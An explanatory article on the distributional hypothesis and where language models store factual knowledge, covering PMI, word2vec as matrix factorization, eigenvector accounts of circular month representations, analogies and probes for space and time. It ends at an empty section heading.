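# The distributional hypothesis and the location of factual knowledge in language models

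## What the distributional hypothesis says, and what it is asked to explain

The distributional hypothesis is the claim that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists developed it in the 1950s as part of a method for describing languages, and computer scientists later used it to calculate with word meanings. It is now also commonly used to explain large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers train these networks to predict text, without building in a grammar, a dictionary or a database of facts. Yet the trained models write grammatical sentences, use words aptly and can state that Paris is the capital of France. The usual explanation is that the patterns of words in text carry enough information about grammar, meaning and facts for a model that predicts text well to learn all three.

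That explanation asks a great deal of a hypothesis about word similarity, and considerably more than its first author claimed for it.

### Harris, Firth and the company of words

*Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) gives the example "I just took my __ to the vet", where "cat" and "dog" both fit the gap. "Carburettor" does not. Someone who had never seen either animal could collect thousands of such sentences and conclude that the two words belong close together. Cats and dogs play similar parts in people's lives, so people write similar sentences about them, and the analyst reasons back from the sentences to the likeness that caused them.

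The American linguist Zellig Harris made the idea precise in *Distributional Structure* (1954), where he defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments. An environment is an actual array of other elements, each in a particular position, that form an utterance together with the element. The elements can be sounds, parts of words or whole words. Many later computer models ignored position and only counted neighbours.

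Harris compares "oculist" with "eye-doctor" and "lawyer". "Oculist" and "eye-doctor" share almost every environment, apart from odd sentences such as one explaining that an oculist is an eye-doctor under a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some environments with "oculist" but seldom appears where people talk about having their eyes examined. Harris used the degree of overlap to infer both meaning and grammatical class. Words with nearly identical environments are synonyms, words with partly overlapping environments differ in meaning roughly in proportion to the mismatch, and words that never share an environment belong to different grammatical classes.

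Harris spelled out the claim's limits. He wrote that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution", which lets us measure how much two words differ in meaning but doesn't explain what either one means. He doubted that anyone could fully define a word from the words that appear around it. He also set truth aside. The sentence about the oculist might still be true with "lawyer" in place of "oculist", but what counts is how often people say such things. Because the hypothesis ignores whether sentences are true, it is an odd basis for a theory of factual knowledge.

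Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, called the hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation". Simple models built on it cannot tell synonyms from antonyms, because antonyms such as "hot" and "cold" appear in much the same sentences. Sahlgren does not think this refutes the hypothesis, since people judge similarity quickly and consistently without first distinguishing kinds of similarity. The example does show that "similar" covers several relations that are separate in a dictionary.

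The other founding text is the British linguist J. R. Firth's *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957), which contains the line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Firth wanted to drop the division between word and idea, and studied utterances as behaviour within a "context of situation", which includes much more than the neighbouring words. Textbooks on language technology cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette, who read both closely in *What company do words keep?*, found that their theories differ in many ways. Harris's theory suits a model that receives only text better than Firth's does.

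### Correlation or cause

*Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis, two different theories that a correlation between contexts and meanings can support. The weak version holds that meaning, whatever it may be, constrains which words people combine, so an analyst who inspects enough combinations can recover part of it. Beth Levin, for example, grouped English verbs by the sentence patterns they allow and then looked for the part of their meaning that each group shared. This procedure does not imply that speakers learned the verbs from those patterns.

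The strong version claims that contexts help form a word's meaning in the mind. The psychologists George Miller and Walter Charles argued in 1991 that people who encounter a word repeatedly form an abstract summary of its contexts, and that this summary is part of what they know when they know the word. Harris made no such claim, and Lenci describes him as firmly opposed to psychological readings of his method.

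Evidence for the weak version is not necessarily evidence for the strong one. Boleda reports that models built from word contexts reproduce people's judgement that "cord" is similar to "string" and not to "smile". But that result is equally consistent with people learning the words by reading and with people learning them by using string and cord, then writing about them. The strong version is also compatible with innate knowledge, since, as Lenci points out, a learner could use innate syntax to decide which contexts to track.

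The causal part is easier to accept for a language model trained only on text, since it could not have learned anything specific to English or to France from any other source. It is harder to establish what the text has produced in the model and where in the network it is located.

### The older picture of three stores

Linguists and psychologists long assumed that different kinds of knowledge are stored in different places. Rules of grammar govern how words combine. A lexicon lists the words, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff, whom Elman (2009) quotes as representative in *On the Meaning of Words and Dinosaur Bones*, describes each entry as a small chunk of sound, syntax and meaning. General facts are stored outside language proper, in a kind of encyclopedia. On this view, the lexicon contains the meaning of "capital", and the encyclopedia contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France.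 The picture has lasted partly because the dictionary is a familiar metaphor, which *From Lexicon to Flexicon* (2022) credits with giving linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists a common vocabulary of lexical entries and lexical access.

The division affected theories of reading. According to two-stage theories, a reader first builds a provisional grammatical analysis from little more than each word's category, and brings in fuller meaning and knowledge of the world a moment later. Elman collected experiments that count against this order. Readers who see "The cop arrested…" expect the cop to be doing the arresting, but those who see "The criminal arrested…" lean further towards a reading in which somebody else arrested the criminal, as in "The criminal arrested by the policeman was innocent". What they know about who arrests whom affects their grammatical analysis in mid-sentence. In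 another experiment, the brain response that marks an unexpected word was larger for "The diver was snorkeling in the pond" than for the same sentence with "ocean".

Elman saw a dilemma for the lexicon. If a verb's entry must contain everything that affects reading so early, it grows to include knowledge of typical events, places and participants. If that knowledge is kept outside the entry, the entry loses almost everything that made it useful. Elman proposed an account that keeps this knowledge but has no lexical entries.

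The model for this was a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that reads a sentence word by word and predicts the next word. At each step it also receives its own previous internal state as input. After training, the internal states for nouns were separate from those for verbs, and each group contained smaller groups of words with related meanings. A word acted as a stimulus that moved the network from one state to another, not as a key to an entry in a stored list. The size and direction of the move depended on the preceding words and on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

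Elman conceded that the information in a lexicon is still present in such a system and has to be accounted for. The reading experiments show that knowledge of events and knowledge of grammar interact early, but they do not show that the two are stored together, because two separate stores with a fast connection could produce the same reading times. The networks, which are far smaller than a brain or a modern language model, show that word knowledge is possible without dictionary entries.

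### Three claims under one name

People who explain language models by the distributional hypothesis may mean any of three claims. The similarity claim, which Harris made, is that the more similar the contexts in which two words appear, the more similar their meanings. The learnability claim is much broader. It is that a learner can acquire grammar, word meanings and facts by observing which words occur together. The shared-storage claim is that a trained model keeps grammar, word meanings and facts in the same weights rather than in separate parts.

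The similarity claim could hold even if learnability did not. "Paris" and "Rome" have similar contexts, since both cities are capitals with mayors, airports and tourists. The claim correctly predicts that the two words will be similar, but that similarity doesn't help a learner decide which city is the capital of France. For that, the learner needs the link between "Paris" and "France", which occur together in sentences. Sahlgren uses a distinction from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure. Words that co-occur have a syntagmatic relation, as "wolf" and "hungry" do in "the wolf is hungry". Words that could replace each other, such as "hungry" and "thirsty" in the same sentence, have a paradigmatic relation. Similarity of meaning is mostly paradigmatic, while facts appear in text primarily as syntagmatic relations. Co-occurrence alone is still not enough, because "France" also occurs with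 "Lyon", "wine" and "Germany", and the learner has to find out which co-occurring word names the capital.

Grammar raises a similar difficulty. One early proposal represented a sentence as the sum of its words' vectors (lists of numbers). Lenci notes that this gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same representation. The sum preserves the similarities between words but loses who bit whom. Some facts may also be scarce in the text. Lenci mentions that the distributional models of the time had trouble extracting the typical colours of things, such as the yellow of bananas, presumably because writers rarely mention them.

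So learnability needs its own evidence, and many linguists used to think it false even for grammar. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that neither "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English, so any statistical model would reject both on the same grounds, although only the first is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2025), in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*, counter this argument with controlled comparisons. In one of them, experimenters gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compared the probabilities of "are" and "is". GPT-2 always gave the correct verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so in 79% of cases when it was singular. People who have to produce the right verb in such sentences succeed about 85% of the time. This is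 good evidence that a network can learn one non-trivial piece of grammar from text, but it doesn't show that a network can learn facts that way.

Different kinds of knowledge can all be learned from distribution without being stored together. A program could process a billion sentences and store what it learned separately as a list of word classes, a thesaurus and a table of countries with their capitals. Harris saw a corresponding gap in the human case. He distinguished whether a distributional structure exists in the language from whether it exists in the speakers, and called the latter a question of fact that the analysis of utterances does not fully investigate. His example was the word "analyticity". A linguist who knew "analytic", "periodic" and "periodicity" could have predicted it before anyone used it. When a speaker finally coined the word, this showed that the speaker had the habit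 of joining "-ic" to "-ity" at that moment, but not whether the habit had been there before. Similarly, output that fits a pattern is weak evidence about how a language model represents the pattern internally.

Grammar, word frequency and plausibility all affect the probability that a language model assigns to a string. In an example from Futrell and Mahowald, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, some 64 times less, because its words are rarer. But separate parts of the network could each contribute to a string's probability, so the probability alone does not show whether the model stores its knowledge of grammar and its knowledge of the world together.

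### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" typically becomes five tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in a table with one row per vocabulary item. This vector is the token's static embedding, and it is the same for "France" in every text. Boleda calls these embeddings "effectively the lexicon" of the model, and in that sense a transformer has the enumerated list that Elman wanted to do without. But a row in the table is a poor dictionary entry, because it contains no definition and the single row for "mouse" covers both the animal and the computer device.

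The five vectors then go through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and about a hundred in some large ones. Each position in the sentence has a hidden state, a vector that starts as the embedding. Each layer changes it in two steps.

Attention comes first and is the only step that moves information between positions. For the last position, "is", the layer computes a query vector q from the hidden state there, and a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ from the hidden state at each position j. It scores each position by q·kⱼ/√d, where d is the length of the key vectors, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then sums the value vectors with these weights and adds the result to the hidden state at "is". In models that predict the next token, a position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so "France" can take in information from "capital"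 but not from "is".

The feed-forward layer (also called the MLP) comes next and processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W₁, applies a simple non-linear function f, multiplies by a second matrix W₂ and adds the result to h, so that h becomes h + W₂f(W₁h). Some researchers describe these layers as the model's memory.

After a few layers, the hidden state at a position reflects much more than the token there. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, give the example of "ape", which gets one representation in a sentence about an ape eating a banana and another in a sentence about a fighter who "went ape mode". In the same way, the state at "is" comes to depend on "capital" and "France", even though the embedding of "is" encodes neither word.

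After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state at "is" with an output vector for each item in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A competent model gives "Paris" a high probability. It also gives some probability to "a", "the" and "located", which could also continue the sentence. English grammar makes "of" very unlikely, and the meaning of "capital" favours the names of cities, but preferring "Paris" to "Rome" requires the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

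In training, the model makes this kind of prediction on text whose next token is already known. The training program computes the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the next token is "Paris", the program adjusts the embeddings, the attention weights and the feed-forward weights together. Nothing labels the example as geography rather than grammar. The procedure therefore provides no separate store for facts, but it does not prevent one part of the network from specialising in them.

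### The dispute over reference

A long tradition in philosophy would deny that any of this involves meaning. Lenci quotes David Lewis: "Semantics with no treatment of truth-conditions is not semantics." On Lewis's view, understanding "Paris is the capital of France" means knowing how the world must be for the sentence to be true, which depends on a city and a country rather than on other words. Boleda divides the objection into two parts. The first is that models learn only from text. The second is that they cannot refer to a particular thing, the way Boleda does when saying "The cat is sleeping" about a cat called Lola. Models that also take in images have weakened the first objection, but Boleda considers the problem of reference unresolved.

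In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that language models trained only on linguistic expressions cannot learn meaning, however much data they have. They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which normally concerns something outside language. The training data contain only the expressions. They illustrate the argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. It chats convincingly until one of the people, facing an angry bear with only some sticks, asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and has nothing useful to offer. The example has held up poorly as a prediction, since current chatbots readily give this kind of advice. Their success does not refute the argument, however, because it depends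 on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that many words have meaning without a clear referent, and that much of a concept's meaning lies in its role, that is, its relations to other concepts. A model trained on text could have internal states related in this way. They think one has to examine those states to find out whether a given model does, because its design and training objective cannot settle the question. The idea has roots in the same structuralism that produced the distributional hypothesis. Sahlgren cites Saussure's example of French "mouton" and English "sheep", which can refer to the same animal but differ in value because English has a second word, "mutton", for the meat. The relational view seems more natural for kinship terms or arithmetic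 than for "red" or "pain", where much of what people know does not come from other words.

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen take a position between the two camps. They ask how models without senses or bodies can capture so much about meaning, and suggest that generations of speakers with senses and bodies shaped the statistics of language.

Researchers can study where a model stores facts without settling this dispute, because both sides can observe the evidence. Researchers write a factual association as a subject, a relation and an object, such as France, capital, Paris. They can check whether a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", switch off part of the network and check again, or alter some weights until the answer becomes "Rome". These tests work whether or not the model knows which city "Paris" refers to. Bender and Koller could describe the result as a change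 in the strings a model produces, and Piantadosi and Hill could describe it as a change in the role of a concept, but they would be describing the same weights and outputs.

The dispute does affect the work on one question, what counts as a single fact. Suppose an altered model completes the test sentence with "Rome" but still recommends the Eiffel Tower to a traveller who wants to see the French capital. If meaning lies in relations among concepts, the model largely retains the old fact, whereas if only the strings matter, one string has changed and another has not. Either way, the experimenters have to decide before the test which rewordings and consequences belong to the fact they are looking for.

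## From co-occurrence counts to the geometry of word vectors

If a learner can pick up grammar, meanings and facts from which words occur together, a table of co-occurrences should contain much of that knowledge. A program can build this table without a neural network by sliding a window along the text, for example two words to either side of each word, and counting every pair of words that falls inside it. The table doesn't record word order or which sentence a pair came from, so it holds much less information than the text, but it is simple enough that researchers can prove what certain models will learn from it.

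### Counting against chance

Raw counts are misleading because a word such as "the" occurs near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI), which Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks introduced to language research in 1990, compares how often two words co-occur with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) ]

P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(i, j) is the frequency of the pair. Suppose that P(Paris) = 0.01, P(France) = 0.02 and P(Paris, France) = 0.002. These figures are far too high for real text, but they keep the arithmetic short. By chance, the pair would have a frequency of 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. The actual frequency is 10 times that, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.30. A PMI of zero means the two words co-occur as often as expected by chance, and a negative PMI means they co-occur less often.

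A PMI table contains both of the relations that Sahlgren took from Saussure. The cell for "Paris" and "France" gives the strength of their syntagmatic relation. The rows for "Paris" and "Rome" show a paradigmatic relation, since both have high values for words such as "mayor" and "airport". But the table's only information about how Paris is related to France is the number 2.30, which would be the same if Paris were the largest city in France but not its capital.

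PMI is unreliable for word pairs that occur rarely or never. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of log 0, or minus infinity. Two words that each occur once in a billion pairs, and occur together, have a PMI of 20.7 based on a single sentence.

### Compressing the table

A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives a table of 100 million cells. If each word instead gets a vector of 200 numbers, there are only 2 million numbers in total. Vectors that short cannot reproduce every cell, so at best they capture patterns that many words share.

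Latent semantic analysis (LSA), which Scott Deerwester and colleagues published in 1990, starts from a table of how often each word appears in each document. It then uses singular value decomposition to rewrite the table as a sum of simple patterns, largest first. Each pattern is one number per row multiplied by one number per column. Keeping only the largest patterns gives every word and document a short vector. GloVe, published in 2014, uses a table of word pairs and fits the logarithm of their co-occurrence directly, as Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) note in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*.

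The best-known method, word2vec, published by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues in 2013, learns vectors directly from text without building the table of co-occurrence counts. The version that most theory deals with gives each word two vectors, w for when it is the central word and c for when it is a neighbour. The program reads real pairs from the text and, for each one, makes k false pairs by drawing neighbours at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that σ(w·c) = 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) comes close to the probability that a pair is real.

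Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which number each dot product w·c should settle on. Take a text with a million pairs and the frequencies above. "Paris" and "France" form 2,000 real pairs. With k = 5, the program makes 50,000 false pairs for "Paris", of which 2%, or 1,000, contain "France". Of the 3,000 times the program meets this pair, it is real 2,000 times, so the best probability is 2/3. The dot product that gives 2/3 is log 2, or 0.69, which is the PMI of 2.30 minus log 5. The same reasoning holds for every pair:

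w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

So word2vec, which processes one pair at a time, implicitly factorizes a shifted PMI table, splitting it into two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors.

The result depends on the vectors having enough dimensions to set every dot product independently, and in practice they have far too few. Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 189,533. With k = 1, the training objective ended 31.4% away from its theoretical optimum with 100 dimensions and 7.4% away with 1,000. When the dot products cannot all be right, word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Levy and Goldberg also tried ordinary singular value decomposition, which gives every cell the same weight, on a version of the table with no negative values. These vectors did at least as well as word2vec's on word similarity but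 worse on analogies. Their equation therefore identifies the table that word2vec compresses, but not which information the compression preserves.

### What survives compression

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered that question for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its loss with a simpler approximation that is accurate when the dot products are small, used one vector per word instead of two, and chose a convenient weighting of the pairs. With these changes, training amounts to making the dot products of the word vectors match a different table, M*, as closely as possible in squared error:

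M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

For "Paris" and "France" this is (0.002 − 0.0002) / 0.0011 = 1.64, compared with a PMI of 2.30. The two measures are nearly equal when a pair occurs about as often as chance predicts, and they differ more as the association grows.

| Frequency of pair relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (never occurs) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
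| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 2.00 |

M* stays between −2 and 2, so a few extreme pairs cannot dominate the fit, but strong and extremely strong associations get nearly the same value.

The solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector of a table is a pattern, with one number for each word, that keeps its shape when multiplied by the table and only changes in size. The factor by which it grows or shrinks is its eigenvalue. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of M*, from the largest eigenvalue λ₁ downwards, the best d-dimensional vector for word i is

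(√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

apart from a rotation of the whole set, which leaves all dot products unchanged. Compression therefore keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues and discards the others. Karkada and colleagues proved this for the end point of training. They also derived, with a less rigorous argument, that a model starting from very small random vectors learns the patterns one after another, largest first.

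They checked the simplifications on 2 billion words of Wikipedia. The first three directions that word2vec learned corresponded to biography, government and geography, and their simplified model learned nearly the same ones. By the hundredth direction, the words had no obvious theme. On a standard test of analogies, word2vec scored 68.0% and vectors calculated directly from M* scored 66.3%, which is good evidence that the simplified theory describes real word2vec. Vectors from PMI with its negative values set to zero scored 50.6%. Vectors from plain PMI scored only 8.4%, because a squared-error fit to plain PMI is determined mostly by pairs that almost never occur.

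### Why cyclic concepts form circles

Researchers can use this result to predict the arrangement of a group of words from the group's part of the M* table. In a hypothetical example with the four seasons, M* depends only on how far apart two seasons are. It is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones.

| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
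| Spring | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Summer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Autumn | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Winter | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it moved one place to the right. Every row adds up to 1.8, so the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.8. It gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate them. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts spring with autumn. Multiplying it by the table returns the same pattern, so its eigenvalue is 1. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts summer with winter, also has an eigenvalue of 1. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.4 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2.

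If we scale the two patterns with eigenvalue 1 to length 1 each and use them as the axes of a graph, spring is at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). The four seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. Unequal eigenvalues would stretch the circle into an ellipse. The smallest pattern moves spring and autumn slightly up from the page and summer and winter slightly down, which bends the circle into a saddle.

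The argument works for any number of words arranged in a cycle, provided that co-occurrence depends only on distance. The eigenvectors are then waves around the cycle, and most come in pairs, a sine and a cosine, with equal eigenvalues. If co-occurrence also falls off smoothly with distance, the waves that rise and fall once per cycle have the largest eigenvalues apart from the constant pattern, so compression preserves them best. Plotting this sine against its cosine gives a circle, even though no part of the training procedure refers to calendars or circles.

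### Months, years and places

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved the general result and tested it on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. Co-occurrence between two months depended mainly on the interval between them, and the word vectors formed the predicted circle. "May" was an exception because its vector also reflects its use as a verb, so they left it out when calculating the axes. They then gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google language model with about 2 billion parameters, prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and found that the hidden states at the last token also formed a circle. Storan and colleagues repeated the word-vector test on only 17 million words and found that successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 for evenly spaced months.

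Historical years have a beginning and an end, so Karkada and colleagues predicted that they would form an open, rippling curve. The years from 1700 to 2020 mostly followed this curve in both the word vectors and Gemma 2 2B. The word vectors had kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia contains so much about those years that they break the regular dependence on distance. Gemma 2 2B had similar hidden states for years such as 1735 and 1835 because it processes each digit as a separate token.

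For the 48 contiguous US states, the researchers assumed that how often two states' names co-occur depends only on the distance between the states on the map. The predicted patterns varied slowly across the country, and similar ones appeared in the word vectors, in a text embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B. This match is looser than the one for months. Because states are unevenly spaced, the researchers had to calculate the prediction numerically. They also dropped Gemma's largest pattern because it mostly separated one-word names from names such as "New York".

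The same mathematics applies to sequences without words. Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry and tested it on the chords in 371 Bach chorales. Their predicted positions for the 24 major and minor chords matched vectors made from the chord counts with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. So these shapes can come from regularities in a sequence of symbols, whatever the symbols stand for.

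### Months that never occur together

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle arises because the model reads many sentences that mention two months. In the table, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level, which made all 144 month-by-month cells of M* zero. Their abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they did not change the text. They then calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products between their vectors closely matched the erased values.

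The months still form a circle because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Neighbouring months therefore have similar rows even when the table contains no direct link between them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

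This robustness arises because the eigenvalues of the seasonal patterns grow in proportion to N, the number of words that vary with the seasons. Erasing the links between the 12 months sets the same 144 cells to zero however large N is, so with enough seasonal words it barely affects the leading eigenvectors. The vectors must also be compressed, because vectors with as many dimensions as there are words could reproduce the 144 zeros. Shorter vectors have to rely on patterns from the rest of the vocabulary, which put the months back in order.

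Deleting the actual sentences would be a somewhat different test, since it would also remove any seasonal words in them. Hsiao-Yu Chiang, Jose Camacho-Collados and Zachary Pardos did this for analogies in 2020. They removed the sentences that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies still held. So deleting every direct statement of some kinds of knowledge from the training text would not remove that knowledge from the model.

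### Analogies and categories

In word2vec, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a model in which each word has yes-or-no attributes, such as whether it is female and whether it is royal. Each attribute independently makes two words more likely to co-occur if they match on it and less likely if they differ.

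Suppose a match in gender multiplies the chance level by 1.5 and a mismatch by 0.5, while a match in royalty multiplies it by 1.8 and a mismatch by 0.2. "King" then occurs with "prince" at 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times the chance level, "queen" at 0.9 times, "man" at 0.3 times and "woman" at 0.1 times. The ratio of "king" to "queen" is therefore 3, the same as the ratio of "man" to "woman". Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into equal differences, so the PMI rows for "king" and "queen" differ by the same amount as those for "man" and "woman" for every neighbouring word. The word vectors derived from these rows therefore also form a parallelogram.

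Real words do not have such tidy attributes, and not every combination of attributes has a word. Korchinski and colleagues showed that the parallelograms persist despite random noise and the removal of 85% of the words. They also removed the direct co-occurrences between paired words from Wikipedia's table, one family of analogies at a time, and accuracy hardly fell. The model does not cover words with several senses, such as "bank".

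Analogies between word vectors come close to factual associations. In an example from Karkada and colleagues' 2025 paper, adding the vectors for "Japan" and "Paris" and subtracting the vector for "France" gives a result nearest to "Tokyo", the capital of Japan. This works because people write about different countries and their capitals in similar ways.

Category relations such as "an owl is a bird" need a different model because they form a hierarchy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones. They found that co-occurrence in Wikipedia falls roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words. For instance, "tree" occurs more with "plant" than with "organism". They proved that, in an idealized hierarchy where each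 category splits in two, the leading patterns make the broadest distinctions. In their example, the first pattern has the same sign for every word, the next separates animals from plants, and later ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

Nava and Wyart sampled many 15-word trees from WordNet and compared the predicted patterns with those in word2vec-style vectors and in Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B. Both matched the theory much better than they did with the words shuffled. For Gemma, they used the output vectors that the model compares with its final hidden state. Like static embeddings, these are the same in every text, so the test gives little evidence about hidden states. The theory also reproduced Kiho Park and colleagues' finding that the direction from a category to a subcategory is nearly perpendicular to the category's own direction. Park and colleagues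 explained this by its usefulness to the model, but vectors calculated from co-occurrence alone have nearly the same property.

### Maps and timelines in large models

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024) is one of the best-known reports of factual structure inside language models. As *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes, they ran news headlines and the names of places, historical figures and artworks through Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta. They trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to predict each place's location or each item's date. The predictions were accurate for many names the probes had not seen in training, which Gurnee and Tegmark took as evidence that the models represent space and time.

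The co-occurrence theory gives another explanation of why such probes succeed. If nearby places appear together in text, the leading patterns vary slowly across the map, and a weighted sum of them can approximate latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error, which shrinks as the probe uses more patterns. They confirmed the predicted rate of decrease with word vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, found chronological and geographic order in the output of embedding models by projecting the vectors, without training a probe.

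A static embedding is therefore a natural control for claims about what a language model has learned beyond co-occurrence. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) cites a 2021 comparison in which BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 predicted the coordinates of cities no better than word2vec. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that the comparison covered only a few hundred cities and small models, but they did not try static embeddings on their own data. The 2026 paper reruns several published analyses with such embeddings. Where language models do better, it tests whether they merely sort places into the right countries and events into the right centuries, or also arrange them correctly within each group, as a map or timeline requires. It also finds that static embeddings pass the checks that earlier researchers used to rule out explanations based on word associations.

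Results for New York City show why the finer scale matters. For places within the city, the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 had an R² of 0.219, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *How High Is 0.6?* reproduced that score almost exactly and concluded that cues in the names could account for such results. Probes on larger models scored higher, but those models may just make better use of the cues.

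The maps may be real even if their coordinates come from co-occurrence, and a model could use them to answer questions about distance. But a successful probe cannot show that the model built its map from anything richer than word associations.

### How far the theory reaches

The theorems cover only pairs of words and static vectors. The agreement with language models has been observed, not proved, and most of the detailed tests use two small Gemma models. Karkada and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the agreement. Earlier studies, some by one of the same authors, suggest that language models learn simple correlations between tokens before more complex patterns, so later learning may build on the geometry that pairs of words provide. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses next-token prediction directly, which is closer to how language models train. It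 also finds that concepts emerge as leading patterns in the training data, although it uses a simplified model and a different matrix from PMI.

One of Karkada and colleagues' own results shows that co-occurrence counts do not fully explain how a model uses context. When they gave Gemma 2 2B the names of the months alone, "May" was out of place on the circle in every layer. When the prompt made clear that the word was a month, "May" moved towards its proper position from layer to layer. A static embedding cannot adjust to context in this way, and Karkada and colleagues leave the explanation to future theory. The co-occurrence table also leaves out word order.

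The theory works best for smooth or widely shared properties. The name of a company's chief executive is neither, because it does not vary gradually with the company's location or place in the alphabet, and it cannot be inferred from facts about other companies. The theorems do not cover this case directly, but their conditions suggest that the theory would work less well for it.

Suppose that a company and its chief executive are linked only by their own cell in the table. No value in M* exceeds 2, so the two words alone can produce a pattern with an eigenvalue of at most 4. A property shared by 1,000 words has an eigenvalue of about 100, even if it moves each pair's value only 0.1 above or below zero. A model with limited dimensions would learn the shared property first and might never learn the isolated pair. The same argument explains why the circle of months survives the loss of 144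 cells and implies that a single cell contributes almost nothing to the leading patterns.

In practice the link is spread across many cells, because a chief executive's name also occurs with the company's products, rivals and home city. That would place the name in the right region of the vector space. But the founder, the finance director and the previous chief executive occur with the same words, and the table combines text from all years. It also has only one row for "Smith", shared by every executive of that name. Capitals are an easier case, since Tokyo differs from Osaka in ways that many other capitals share, such as having embassies and a parliament.

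Longer vectors would help with part of the problem, because with enough dimensions Levy and Goldberg's equation gives every pair its own PMI, including the company and its chief executive. The vectors would then contain a strong association between the two names, but not the fact that one runs the other. The theorems also leave out much of what a transformer can do. It can use word order and combine "chief executive of" with the company's name before it answers, and its feed-forward layers can hold associations that do not fit into the static vectors. It may also use vector arithmetic for some facts. The geometry of word vectors could therefore explain why a model guesses a plausible businessperson, while the right name depends on other parts of the network.

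## Training experiments that change the text a model learns from

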